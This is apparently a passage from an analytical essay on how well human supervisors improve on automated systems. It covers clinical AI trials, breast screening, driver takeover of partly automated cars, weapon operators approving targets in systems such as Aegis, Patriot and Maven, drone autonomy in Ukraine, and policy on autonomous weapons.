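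Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the machine at a task are also better at judging when to trust it. This is a plausible hypothesis, but the bird and hotel-review tasks differ in other ways. For example, it may be easier to see that a label doesn't fit a picture than that a review is fake.

The type of task also mattered. In decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.27). In creation tasks, where they produced something open-ended such as a text or an image, it did better than either alone (*g* = 0.19). Only 34 of the results came from creation tasks, so that gain could be due to chance, but the difference between the two types of task was statistically significant.

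A later study of end-of-life care fits the pattern. In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, 30 healthcare professionals rated the medical validity of explanations written for hypothetical intensive care cases. AI drafts revised by a physician scored 4 or more about 85% of the time, compared with 65% for physicians alone and 53% for the AI alone. The result suggests that AI drafts can help doctors write explanations, but it adds little to the usual argument for a human in the loop, because approving or rejecting a machine's output is a decision task.

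Two popular remedies, showing people the system's explanation for its answer or its confidence, made no significant difference to how well they did. Dividing the task so that the machine handles only the parts it does better than people looked more promising, but only three experiments tried it, and their average gain could be due to chance.

The results varied enormously between experiments, so the average loss (−0.23) doesn't predict the result in any particular hospital or court. Picking the better performer after seeing the scores also slightly favours the baseline, since luck can decide which one scores higher. But these problems don't easily explain why adding a person helped in one group of experiments and hurt in the other.

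A bigger limitation is that the collection ends about three months after OpenAI released GPT-4, and most of the systems in it were much narrower than current language models. Newer systems outperform professionals on more tasks, which should make the losses more common if the pattern still holds. It might not hold, because people can question a language model about its reasoning, which they couldn't do with an image classifier.

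### Diagnosis with language models

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), the first well-known trial of this kind, randomly gave some physicians access to a language model and left others with their usual resources. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the 50 physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

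The model alone scored 92% on the same cases. One explanation was that the physicians didn't know how to use it well, so Everett, Bunning and colleagues built a version of GPT-4 designed for collaboration and tested it in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026). The physician and the model each analysed a case, and the model then listed where they agreed and disagreed and criticized both analyses. The 70 physicians averaged 75% with conventional resources, 82% when the model gave a second opinion and 85% when it gave its opinion first. The model alone averaged 87%.

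The gap between the physicians and the model alone was not statistically significant. *From Tool to Teammate*, the team's 2025 preprint, explains that the model's score came from only 30 responses, so this is weak evidence that the two are equally good. The trial does show that better design can recover most of what physicians had been losing. It also found some harm. When physicians answered first and then consulted the model, their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases but fell in 12.

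Everett and colleagues also found that the model's second opinion was less independent than it looked, which made it more likely to repeat the physician's mistakes. They had instructed the model to analyse each case before considering the physician's answer. Yet when it was given the physician's three diagnoses at the start, its own list included all three in 48% of a sample of cases. When the model went first, its list included all three of a physician's diagnoses in only 3%.

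*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports an August 2026 trial in which 46 physicians supervised CORA, a system that looks up medical texts and cites them. The physicians answered each dermatology question alone, then saw CORA's answer and the passages it cited, and could change their own answer. Over 736 decisions, their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

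CORA's own accuracy on these questions works out to 87.5%. It gave 92 wrong answers, and in 31 of those cases the physicians were right because they stuck to their own view. But they were wrong in 67 of the 644 cases that CORA got right, usually because they kept a wrong answer. The physicians made 215 errors alone and 128 with CORA, while CORA alone would have made 92. By the formula in the last section, a reviewer who corrected and introduced errors at these rates would lower the error rate only if the system was wrong more than about 24% of the time.

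This doesn't mean a clinic should let CORA treat patients alone. The physicians had no patient to examine, and the test included only questions for which the software had rated its retrieved texts sufficient, which favours CORA. Everyone also answered alone first, so part of their improvement may have come from thinking about the question twice.

The table compares these results in percentage points. The last column uses whichever of the two did better alone.

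| Task | Human alone | Machine alone | Together | Against human | Against machine | Against the better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews (Vaccaro and colleagues) | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 | −4 | −4 |
| Bird images (Vaccaro and colleagues) | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 | +17 | +9 |
| Diagnostic cases (Goh and colleagues) | 74% | 92% | 76% | +2 | −16 | −16 |
| Diagnostic cases, AI second (Everett and colleagues) | 75% | 87% | 82% | +7 | −5 | −5 |
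| Diagnostic cases, AI first (Everett and colleagues) | 75% | 87% | 85% | +10 | −2 | −2 |
| Dermatology questions (Chanda and colleagues) | 70.8% | 87.5% | 82.6% | +11.8 | −4.9 | −4.9 |

Some doctors now argue that AI alone may soon provide better care than physicians or physician-controlled AI in five tasks, including diagnosis and prescribing (Emanuel and colleagues, *JAMA*, August 2026). epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) summarizes their evidence. In one comparison, OpenAI's o3 model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases. Internists did so in 15.9% of a subset of those cases.

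A gap like that shows that the model beat unaided doctors on those cases, but not what would happen if a doctor reviewed its answers. The pattern Vaccaro and colleagues found suggests that review would make the answers worse. Nearly all the evidence also comes from written or simulated cases, and two of the article's four authors have commercial interests in autonomous care. The article makes an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians. A more cautious paper, *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), pooled clinical trials and found that doctors with AI did not universally outperform AI alone, but it describes the evidence as preliminary and highly uncertain.

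Better decisions may also fail to make patients healthier. NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) reports on a large trial in ordinary clinics, where the tool improved clinicians' decisions but did not significantly change patients' short-term outcomes. Most patients in primary care may recover whatever the clinician decides, in which case a real benefit would be hard to detect.

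### When the machine's advice is wrong

In most trials, the machine is right so often that researchers rarely see whether people resist bad advice, so some researchers plant errors. In the 2025 randomized trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Half received the model's normal recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

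Physicians given normal advice scored 84.9% and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. If the whole loss came from the three cases with flawed advice, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points on average. Participants did not have to read or follow the advice, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of them consulted the model.

The trial had no group working without AI, which makes the result harder to interpret. Physicians who received flawed advice lost the benefit of correct advice, and may also have abandoned correct answers of their own. Only abandoning correct answers is the kind of deference that makes a supervisor dangerous to rely on. The trial clearly shows that trained physicians missed too many errors to protect their scores, but it doesn't show how much worse they did than they would have with no advice.

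An experiment with mammograms separates the two better, because it compares how the same readers did with correct and incorrect suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes how Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82% and 46%. Experience helped here, contrary to the earlier finding that experts are as prone to complacency as novices, but even the very experienced readers got most of the mammograms with incorrect suggestions wrong.

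Chanda and colleagues found a possible reason why people resist some wrong answers and accept others. When physicians had the right answer and CORA had the wrong one, they gave up their answer in 15 of 23 cases if they thought a cited passage supported CORA, but in only 2 of 25 if they thought none did. The numbers are small, and the citations were not randomly assigned. Still, citations are supposed to help supervisors check the machine, and here they may instead have reassured physicians that a wrong answer was right.

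Trials with planted errors exaggerate the overall harm from bad advice, because real systems are usually wrong less than 30% or 50% of the time. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the software gave pathologists a wrong prediction in only 120 of 5,264 readings. Accuracy fell after they saw the software's prediction in 32 readings, and only 12 of those met the strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction. But people may be less alert when errors are this rare, so trials with many planted errors could also make supervisors look more vigilant than they are in practice.

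Supervisors can also trust a machine too little. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports an experiment with 227 radiologists in which the AI outperformed 78% of them on a standard measure of accuracy at reading chest X-rays. Its help did not improve their average accuracy because they gave its output too little weight. Telling supervisors to be more sceptical would help radiologists like those Dratsch studied, who would have done well to ignore the AI's suggestions, but it would hurt those who already trust the AI too little.

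It may work better to tell physicians when to be sceptical. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians worked on six cases with ChatGPT-5.1, which again made errors in three of the cases. Those who were also shown the model's usual accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation scored 7.6 points higher than the others. Three other language models supplied the ratings, so the physicians caught more of ChatGPT's errors partly because those models flagged them.

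### Breast screening

Radiology, the exception that Emanuel and colleagues allow, shows on a large scale what a human check can gain and lose. In British breast screening, two people read each mammogram, and further readers settle certain cases by arbitration. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) replaced the second reader with an AI system from Google, where several of them work. They used past mammograms from 50,000 women, analysed about 45,600 of them and asked 22 readers to arbitrate. The women's later health was known, so the team could check whether the AI had spotted cancers that doctors found only afterwards.

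The final results with AI were about as good as with two human readers. The arrangement with AI found 49.2% of the cancers, compared with 48.0%, and correctly cleared 96.8% of the women without cancer, compared with 96.5%. The detection rates are low partly because the total includes cancers that appeared up to 39 months later, many of which no human reader had seen on the original images. Using AI halved the number of ordinary readings but increased the number of arbitrations by about half.

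If the clinic had recalled every woman whom either the first reader or the AI flagged, it would have recalled about 5,300 women without cancer. Arbitration would have reduced that number to about 1,400. But the arbitrators also overruled the AI on 93 women who did have cancer. Doctors found 13 of these cancers at the original screening, 28 between screenings and 52 at the next one.

Not all 93 can fairly be counted as cancers that the AI found and people dismissed. Of the 84 with a recorded location, the AI had marked the wrong place in 36, so its alarm was right partly by luck. In other cases it had marked only the cancer. Many of the women had older mammograms, which the arbitrators often said influenced their decision. Extra context is supposed to be one of people's main advantages over software, but here it sometimes seems to have led them to dismiss a cancer.

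Whether the human check improved outcomes depends on how one weighs needless recalls against missed cancers. Arbitration spared about 3,900 healthy women a recall, but it also dismissed about 117 cancers that the first reader or the AI had flagged, including the 93. It therefore missed one cancer for about every 33 healthy women spared. A recall means anxiety and more tests, while a missed cancer may mean later treatment, or no difference if the tumour would have been equally treatable at the next screening. The figures also don't show what the AI would have done alone, because a human had read every mammogram first. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of research up to 2025, concludes that AI is well supported as a second reader but that there isn't enough evidence to let it replace the radiologist.

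### Taking over a car

A radiologist can look at an image again, but a driver supervising a partly automated car may have only seconds to react. The car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches, which makes the driver a human on the loop. Banks, Shaw and Large's *Keeping the Driver in the Loop* reviews research available by about 2017 on how well drivers take back control.

In one experiment, drivers who received eight seconds' warning before taking over did about as well as people who had been driving all along. In another, drivers needed seven seconds to take over safely. In emergencies, drivers of partly automated cars took from 1.2 to 15 seconds to respond. At 100 kilometres an hour, a car covers about 195 metres in seven seconds and more than 400 in fifteen.

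A driver can respond to a takeover request before being fully in control of the car. Most errors occur in the seconds just after the takeover, and drivers can need 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again, by which time the car has gone about a kilometre. Banks and colleagues also warn against designing for the average driver, because a warning timed for the average driver comes too late for the slowest. In the 2018 Uber crash, even an immediate alert would have come only 1.3 seconds before impact, too late for nearly all drivers.

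These studies mostly measure drivers who receive a warning. In May 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a trailer crossing a Florida highway, and the driver died. The car didn't brake or warn the driver, and the driver took no action. Investigators found that the car had detected the driver's hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of a 37-minute trip. A supervisor who gets no warning has to notice the danger before responding to it, and the takeover times don't include the time needed to notice.

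Banks and colleagues conclude that drivers must stay in the loop at all times while cars still depend on them, but that automation can deliver its full benefits only if the driver does none of the driving. These views are compatible because both imply that the worst arrangement is a car that usually drives itself but sometimes urgently needs the driver's help.

Removing the driver requires evidence that the car is safe alone, which is slow to collect because crashes are rare. Banks and colleagues cite a calculation that a car would have to drive 725,000 miles without a crash to show with 99% confidence that it crashes less often than human drivers. To show the same for fatal crashes, it would have to drive 300 million miles without one. The reasoning is that a car only as safe as a human driver would have a chance of *e*^−*n* of avoiding any crash over *n* times the average distance between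 crashes, and that chance falls to 1% when *n* is about 4.6. A fleet that has crashes can still show that it is safer than human drivers, but it needs to drive further.

Driverless taxis now provide some of those miles. Waymo, an American company that runs them in several cities, reports far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers have in the areas it serves. Waymo's own researchers make this comparison, and the company has an interest in the result, but outsiders can check part of it because American regulators require companies to report crashes. The human average includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so a car could beat it without being safer than a careful driver. Comparisons of injury crashes are also more reliable than comparisons of minor ones, because police never hear about many of the minor crashes that human drivers have.

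Even a perfect record of this kind would compare a machine alone with a human alone. It wouldn't show how the same car would do with an attentive supervisor, who might prevent some of the remaining crashes or cause new ones by grabbing the wheel. The taxis also get some human help. Waymo employs remote staff who give the software guidance in confusing situations, such as a blocked road, though the company says the software keeps control of the driving. The staff can help a car that has stopped and can wait for an answer, but they can't replace a driver who has to brake within a second, so the record is still evidence about how well the machine handles emergencies on its own.

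### Where people improved on the machine

Some of the clearest support for supervision comes from courts and welfare offices, where the machines are weaker. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, 2024) describes a randomized trial of a risk score given to a judge deciding whether to require cash bail. The score did not make the judge's decisions more accurate, but replacing the judge with the score or a language model would have made them less accurate. The lack of improvement differs from the average pattern in Vaccaro and colleagues' collection, where people who were better than the machine usually gained from its help.

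Bail decisions are harder to score than dermatology diagnoses because a court can see what a released defendant does, but not what a detained one would have done. Researchers therefore have to estimate some of the right answers. The result also applies only to the algorithms tested, and a better one might outperform the judge.

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied staff who screen calls to a child maltreatment hotline with the help of a risk score. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score they saw was an incorrect estimate of the risk, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. This is better evidence than the reports of child welfare workers who felt tempted to match their estimates to a model's, because it concerns what staff did in real cases. It shows that they could tell some bad scores from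 good ones. Showing that this made children safer would also require data on how often staff wrongly overrode correct scores and what happened to the children afterwards.

The hotline workers could draw on information about the family besides the score, while participants in many experiments have no extra information. When a physician reads only the same written case as a language model, the trial may underestimate what a doctor who meets the patient can add. This is a good reason not to apply the losses in the table directly to a hospital ward, but it doesn't show that a doctor there would produce gains instead.

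### What short experiments miss about disasters

Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that a person who makes a system less accurate on average may still be worth having if they prevent rare but extremely serious errors.

The experiments are much too small to show whether people do this. If a type of disaster never occurs in *n* independent decisions, researchers can be 95% confident only that its rate is below about 3/*n*. That limit is about 1 in 245 for the 736 decisions in the CORA trial and about 1 in 1,750 for the 5,264 pathology readings. A service with a disaster rate just below 1 in 1,750 would have about 570 disasters a year if it made a million decisions in that time.

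A larger experiment of the same kind would still miss a lot. Researchers choose cases with known answers, which excludes faults that nobody has thought of. They usually score each case separately, whereas a real fault can affect thousands of decisions before anyone switches the system off. Participants can't switch it off, so the experiment can't measure the most valuable thing a supervisor might do. But it may also overstate how well people supervise. The CORA sessions took 20 to 30 minutes, about as long as Bainbridge says people can watch a source where little happens. Participants also had a question to answer every minute or two, while a real supervisor may wait years for the one case that matters.

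Accident records cover real disasters but leave out many that supervisors prevented, because a driver who brakes in time usually doesn't report it. Counting only crashes therefore makes supervisors look worse than they are, while counting every intervention makes them look better than they are, because some interventions were unnecessary and the machine would have coped with others.

Suppose that over a year a supervisor adds 1,000 minor errors, each of which does one unit of harm, but might prevent a disaster that would do 50,000 units. If the chance of preventing it is 10%, the expected benefit is 5,000 units, and the supervisor is well worth having. If the chance is 1%, the expected benefit is 500 units, and the supervisor does more harm than good. The decision depends on this chance, but a trial that could measure the minor errors quite accurately could not distinguish 10% from 1%.

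## When a weapon operator approves without deciding

An operator has formal power over a strike if the weapon can't fire without their approval. They have real influence if their judgment would change the result in some plausible situation. Watching the operator press the button confirms only the formal power. To learn whether they have real influence, someone has to ask what would happen if the machine picked out the wrong object, and how the operator would know.

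It is hard to tell from an approval rate whether an operator is deciding or only approving. Suppose an operator approves all 200 targets that a system proposes in a month. They may have checked each one carefully and found nothing wrong, or approved them all without looking. If all 200 targets were genuine, the records will be identical either way, because a careful operator would have acted differently from a careless one only if a target had been false.

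### Aegis and CODE

On a ship with the Aegis defence system, the commander exercises much of their control before any threat appears, by combining what Davidovic calls "doctrines" for the different threats the ship might meet. They might, for example, let Aegis fire by itself at anything that flies just above the water at the speed of a missile, but require approval before it fires at anything that flies like an airliner. If Aegis then destroys an incoming missile, nobody has approved that shot. But the commander had time beforehand to consider which ships and aircraft use the area, and a different choice of doctrine could have produced a different result.

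A commander can therefore have real influence without approving each shot, but only over situations they foresaw. If a friendly aircraft flies in a way the commander didn't expect, Aegis still applies the doctrine, and someone may have only seconds to notice and stop the system.

CODE's operators have more influence at some of their three points of control than at others. When they draw the box that the drones will search, they can use what they know from elsewhere, such as a report that refugees are crossing the area. When they confirm a target or accept a plan of attack, they depend mostly on what the drones send them. Davidovic points out that a large group of drones may be hard for a person to interpret, because the drones constantly share information and change their behaviour in response. The operator may therefore have the most influence when drawing the search box, which is the step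 furthest from the shot.

Real influence doesn't guarantee a good result either. The US Navy's inquiry into the USS Vincennes found that the ship's Aegis system had correctly shown the passenger jet climbing, while crew members under stress reported that it was descending. The captain made a real decision to fire, based partly on their reports. Jones, however, blames the crew for not challenging the system.

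### The tuned operator

Davidovic has a further worry, which applies even when the operator has enough time and understands the system. Armed forces test a weapon like CODE together with trained operators, as they should, since that is how they will use it. If the operators and the weapon together make too many mistakes, the developers have to change something, often the training or the way the screen presents information. They keep adjusting until operators reliably give what the developers consider the right answer. By the time the weapon reaches the field, its makers have made it easy to accept the machine's judgment, and Davidovic doubts that the operator's approval is still a meaningful form of control.

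She imagines software that is better than people at recognizing legitimate targets. In testing, the staff keep distrusting it in certain contexts, such as when a target is next to something that looks like a school bus but isn't, or when lights flash in the right-hand corner of the screen. The developers remove the distracting information. The staff then rely on the software much more often, and later checks show they were right to.

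As it stands, the argument would also wrongly imply that a good radiologist has stopped exercising judgment, since medical schools train students until they reliably give the right answer. An operator whose answers are predictable because they depend on the facts has a lot of influence, since they would answer differently if the facts were different. Flashing lights have nothing to do with whether an object is a target, so removing them should improve the operator's judgment.

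The trouble is that developers can raise test scores either by improving operators' sensitivity to errors or by making them less willing to object, and an overall score doesn't show which they did. Suppose the software proposes 1,000 targets in a trial, of which 980 are legitimate and 20 are not. At first, operators reject 60 of the legitimate targets and 12 of the others, so they are right 93.2% of the time. The developers then try two new designs:

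| Design | Legitimate targets rejected | Wrong targets approved | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original screen | 60 | 8 | 93.2% |
| Screen that helps operators see the evidence | 5 | 8 | 98.7% |
| Screen that leads operators to approve everything | 0 | 20 | 98.0% |

A developer who needs 97% accuracy could accept either new design. With one of them, the operators still stop 12 of the 20 wrongful strikes. With the other, they stop none, and the army could replace them with a switch that is always on. (These numbers are invented.)

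So Davidovic's argument shows that tuning can leave operators approving targets without deciding, and that this can go unnoticed, but not that tuning always has this effect. An army could check for it as a hospital would, by testing operators on enough targets already known to be wrong. Such tests matter even more for an army, because it can't easily find out afterwards whether each person it killed was a legitimate target.

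Her school bus example could be made stronger. In the trial, the object that looked like a bus was never a bus, so hiding it improved the results. In a war, it sometimes will be a bus, and the developers would then have removed the information that could have led an operator to refuse. The operator would still have a working button and might be attentive and skilled, but couldn't use that attention or skill to stop the strike.

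Davidovic wants the same things as people who call for human control, including fewer unnecessary deaths. She fears that armies will settle for "pretend human control" and neglect other remedies, such as not using AI at all for some purposes. Her example is killer robots with facial recognition.

### The Patriot shootdowns

In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning to base, killing both of its crew. The findings of the British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry, published in 2004, describe something close to Davidovic's tuned operator.

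The Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, because of how it was flying. The board found the criteria for this classification too broad. The battery asked the aircraft to identify itself electronically and received no reply. The board thought the Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. The battery was also short of information from elsewhere because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States.

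The crew had about one minute to decide. According to the board, Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The crew members were fully trained, but their training had focused on recognizing generic threats and had not taught them to identify false alarms. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

Ten days later, another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and that operators were trained to trust the software. This suited the heavy missile attacks that Patriot's designers had expected. But in Iraq there were only nine ballistic missile attacks, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions. With so many friendly aircraft in the sky,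 even a very low rate of misclassification was likely to kill someone eventually. The board recommended more operator involvement and control, along with changes to software, displays and training.

The case supports Davidovic's worry about tuning, but also shows that her conclusion isn't inevitable. The crew had trained for a type of war in which hesitating would usually have been the worse mistake. If their training had included false alarms, they might have used their minute differently. More training of the right kind would have increased their influence.

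### Who defers to a machine

Patriot crews learned their trust in the system from the army, but people also bring their own attitudes. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied these attitudes in an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to identify aircraft, and some received advice from a human analyst and others from an AI system. Horowitz and Kahn varied how competent the adviser was said to be and compared the results with participants' knowledge of AI.

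People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Automation bias was strongest among people with a little knowledge and levelled off among those who knew the most. Task difficulty and the description of the adviser's competence also affected people's responses.

This suggests that a short introduction to AI could make an operator more deferential than none would. The evidence is indirect, because Horowitz and Kahn didn't assign people to learn about AI, and people who already know a lot about it may differ in other ways, such as being more confident generally. The participants were also members of the public who faced no danger and whose mistakes would kill nobody. An officer with years of training might do better, though the Patriot crew had training too.

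The finding about competence is more directly relevant to tuning. Telling an army's operators how well a system performed in tests is useful, because they should trust a good system more than a bad one. But it may also make them less likely to question a target when the system is wrong.

### Maven and the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war between the United States and Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, describes it as the American targeting error with the most child casualties this century.

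American forces were using Palantir's Maven Smart System. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) explains that Maven combines satellite images, drone video, radar data and other intelligence, then classifies targets, recommends weapons and prepares strike plans. It uses Anthropic's language model Claude to help rank targets and draft legal justifications for strikes. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Many people worked in parallel, so this rate doesn't show how long anyone spent on a particular target.

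More than 120 members of the House of Representatives asked the Pentagon whether it had used AI to identify the school as a target and, if so, whether a human had verified it. The Pentagon has not published an answer. Most public information about its investigation comes from Bloomberg, which spoke to more than two dozen current and former officials. According to Bloomberg, the investigators found that flawed intelligence, outdated images and over-reliance on AI contributed to the attack. In October, the Pentagon told Bloomberg the investigation was still under way, although officials said it had been nearly complete for months.

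The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* summarizes Bloomberg's findings on how the error went uncorrected. Walls had separated the school from the compound by about 2017, and commercial satellite images from the following year showed a football field and brightly painted structures. An American analyst noted changes to the site in 2019, but in a system separate from the main targeting database. That database still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard when the war began.

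Some staff at Central Command, which carried out the attack, expected Palantir's Maven software to flag outdated or contradictory intelligence. But Palantir's contracts made the government responsible for the quality of the data, according to people familiar with them. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

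Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that officials also blamed cuts to civilian-protection staff and the order for an overwhelming opening assault, which left less time to finalize targets. After the strike, Palantir built tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag problems that people may have missed.

The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* stresses that the available reporting doesn't establish that a machine chose to attack a school. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has said that people kept final authority over what to attack and when. Former military officials told the news site Semafor that humans, not AI, were to blame, because people had supplied Maven with old data.

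Both accounts may be correct. People can have the final authority over a target and still lack the one fact that would make them refuse it. The congressional question about whether a human verified the target is therefore better than asking whether a human approved it. Someone could have checked the coordinates against the database, found that they matched and honestly reported that the target was valid.

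At Minab, the people who relied on Maven apparently trusted it to do a check it was not meant to do. This also differs from the "over-reliance on AI" in the trials with doctors, where a radiologist who accepted a wrong suggestion had the mammogram in front of them and could have seen the error. Telling Maven's users to be more sceptical of its output might not have helped unless they also knew that nobody else had checked the age of the data. Someone who looked at a recent image might have recognized a school, but the public record doesn't show who had such an image or the time to look for one.

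It is also unclear how much difference AI made. In 1999, without anything like Maven, officials misidentified the Chinese embassy in Belgrade as a Yugoslav arms agency, and American aircraft bombed it. George Tenet, the director of the CIA, told Congress that none of the databases used to validate targets contained the embassy's correct location, and that the review process caught neither the database error nor the original misidentification. Several reviewers who all consult the same wrong database provide little more protection than one. At Minab, Maven may have sped up the process and given people a reason to assume that someone or something had already checked the target.

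### Drones that lose contact

Maven's users could at least have stopped the strike before launch. In Ukraine, both sides jam the radio links between drones and their operators, so an operator may lose the ability to intervene mid-attack, and the outcome then depends on what the drone does on its own.

In the most common form of this autonomy, the operator selects a target on the video screen and the drone steers itself over the last stretch, even if it loses the signal. In a report on Ukraine for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Bondar (2025) estimated that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that hit their target from 10–20% to around 70–80%. An increase from 15% to 75% would reduce the number of drones an army needs for each hit from almost seven to fewer than two, on average.

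Here the person has chosen the target, much as a soldier does when firing a self-guided missile. Davidovic describes an American anti-ship missile that can also continue to its target if it loses contact shortly before the attack. The operator can no longer change their mind once contact is lost. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour takes about 18 seconds to cover 500 metres, long enough for a civilian car to come round a corner. But the operator has made a real decision about a particular object, based on what they could see.

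A drone that searches for a new target after losing contact is different, because nobody has seen the object it attacks. The evidence for such drones is thinner. In October 2023, *New Scientist* reported a claim by the Ukrainian company Saker that its drones had carried out autonomous strikes on a small scale. In 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence agency said that a Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets by itself. Both sources have an interest in exaggerating what the drones can do, Saker to promote its product and Ukraine to raise alarm about Russian weapons. *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (News, 2026) notes that public information doesn't always establish how far people were involved in individual attacks. An observer who finds a destroyed truck usually can't tell whether a person or a drone chose it.

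Reliability is also a problem. Ihor Matviyuk, who directs Aero Center, a Ukrainian company that builds partly autonomous drones, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of targets because they are camouflaged. His figure covers missed targets and doesn't measure how often a drone would attack a tractor, the error that matters most to civilians.

### Binding limits and the military case against them

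Human Rights Watch (2026), together with Amnesty International and the campaign Stop Killer Robots, wants a treaty that prohibits some autonomous weapons and regulates the rest. Its reasons include the risk of unlawful and indiscriminate killing, biased algorithms and the difficulty of holding anyone accountable. It also argues that governments should act before these weapons become entrenched, since armed forces are already testing and deploying them.

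The International Committee of the Red Cross puts more weight on prediction. A soldier who fires a bullet knows roughly where it will go, but a person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know what it will strike, or when or where. This makes it hard to follow the laws of war, which require armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. To judge whether harm would be disproportionate, the person has to estimate who is near the target, which they can't do if they don't know where the target will be.

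According to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the Red Cross wants states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. Under the equal-performance test, the objection to unpredictable weapons would no longer apply to a weapon whose effects a commander could predict as well as a bullet's. The ban on targeting people could remain even if the weapon never made a mistake, since many of its supporters think it disrespectful to let a machine decide to kill someone.

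Armed forces also have serious reasons to want fewer limits on autonomous weapons. A ship under attack by many missiles at once may not survive if a person has to approve every shot. When an enemy jams the radio, a drone that needs continuous instructions becomes useless. An army whose drones hit more often can destroy the enemy's guns sooner, lose fewer of its own soldiers, and station fewer drone operators near the front. A government that accepts limits may worry that its enemy won't.

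These reasons don't all support the same degree of autonomy. The argument from speed is very strong for a ship that shoots down missiles, because the attacker sets the pace, but it is weaker for a planned bombing campaign. According to Bloomberg, time was short before the Minab strike partly because the United States decided to attack so many targets at once.

Jamming doesn't always make autonomy necessary. Both armies in Ukraine use drones that trail a thin optical fibre, which radio jamming can't block, so the operator stays in control until impact. The fibre adds weight, limits range and can snag, so it can't always replace autonomy. But jamming is mostly a reason to let a drone finish an attack that a person has started. To justify a drone that chooses its own targets, an army would also have to show that it chooses them well.

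American policy is consistent with all of these arguments. DoDD 3000.09 requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* on the subject explains that this means broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control of it. An Aegis commander who chooses a doctrine could therefore satisfy the requirement without approving any shot.

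The directive, as revised in 2023, also requires realistic testing and requires senior officials to review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. It exempts some weapons from this review, including supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden attacks. The 2012 version required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned craft to ensure that, if communications failed, the weapon would attack only targets that an authorized person had already selected. That rule would allow the Ukrainian drone that completes an attack, but not one that searches for another target, unless the army had approved the second drone as an autonomous weapon.

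Because "appropriate" is flexible, the policy doesn't require a sailor to press a useless button while the ship is under missile attack. But it also lets the department that wants to use a weapon decide how much human judgment the weapon needs, and outsiders have no fixed standard for saying that the department got it wrong.

### Anthropic's objection

In February 2026, the US government and Anthropic fell out over what the military could do with Claude. The Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow two uses: mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. It defined fully autonomous weapons as those that take people out of the loop entirely and automate both the selection of targets and the attack.

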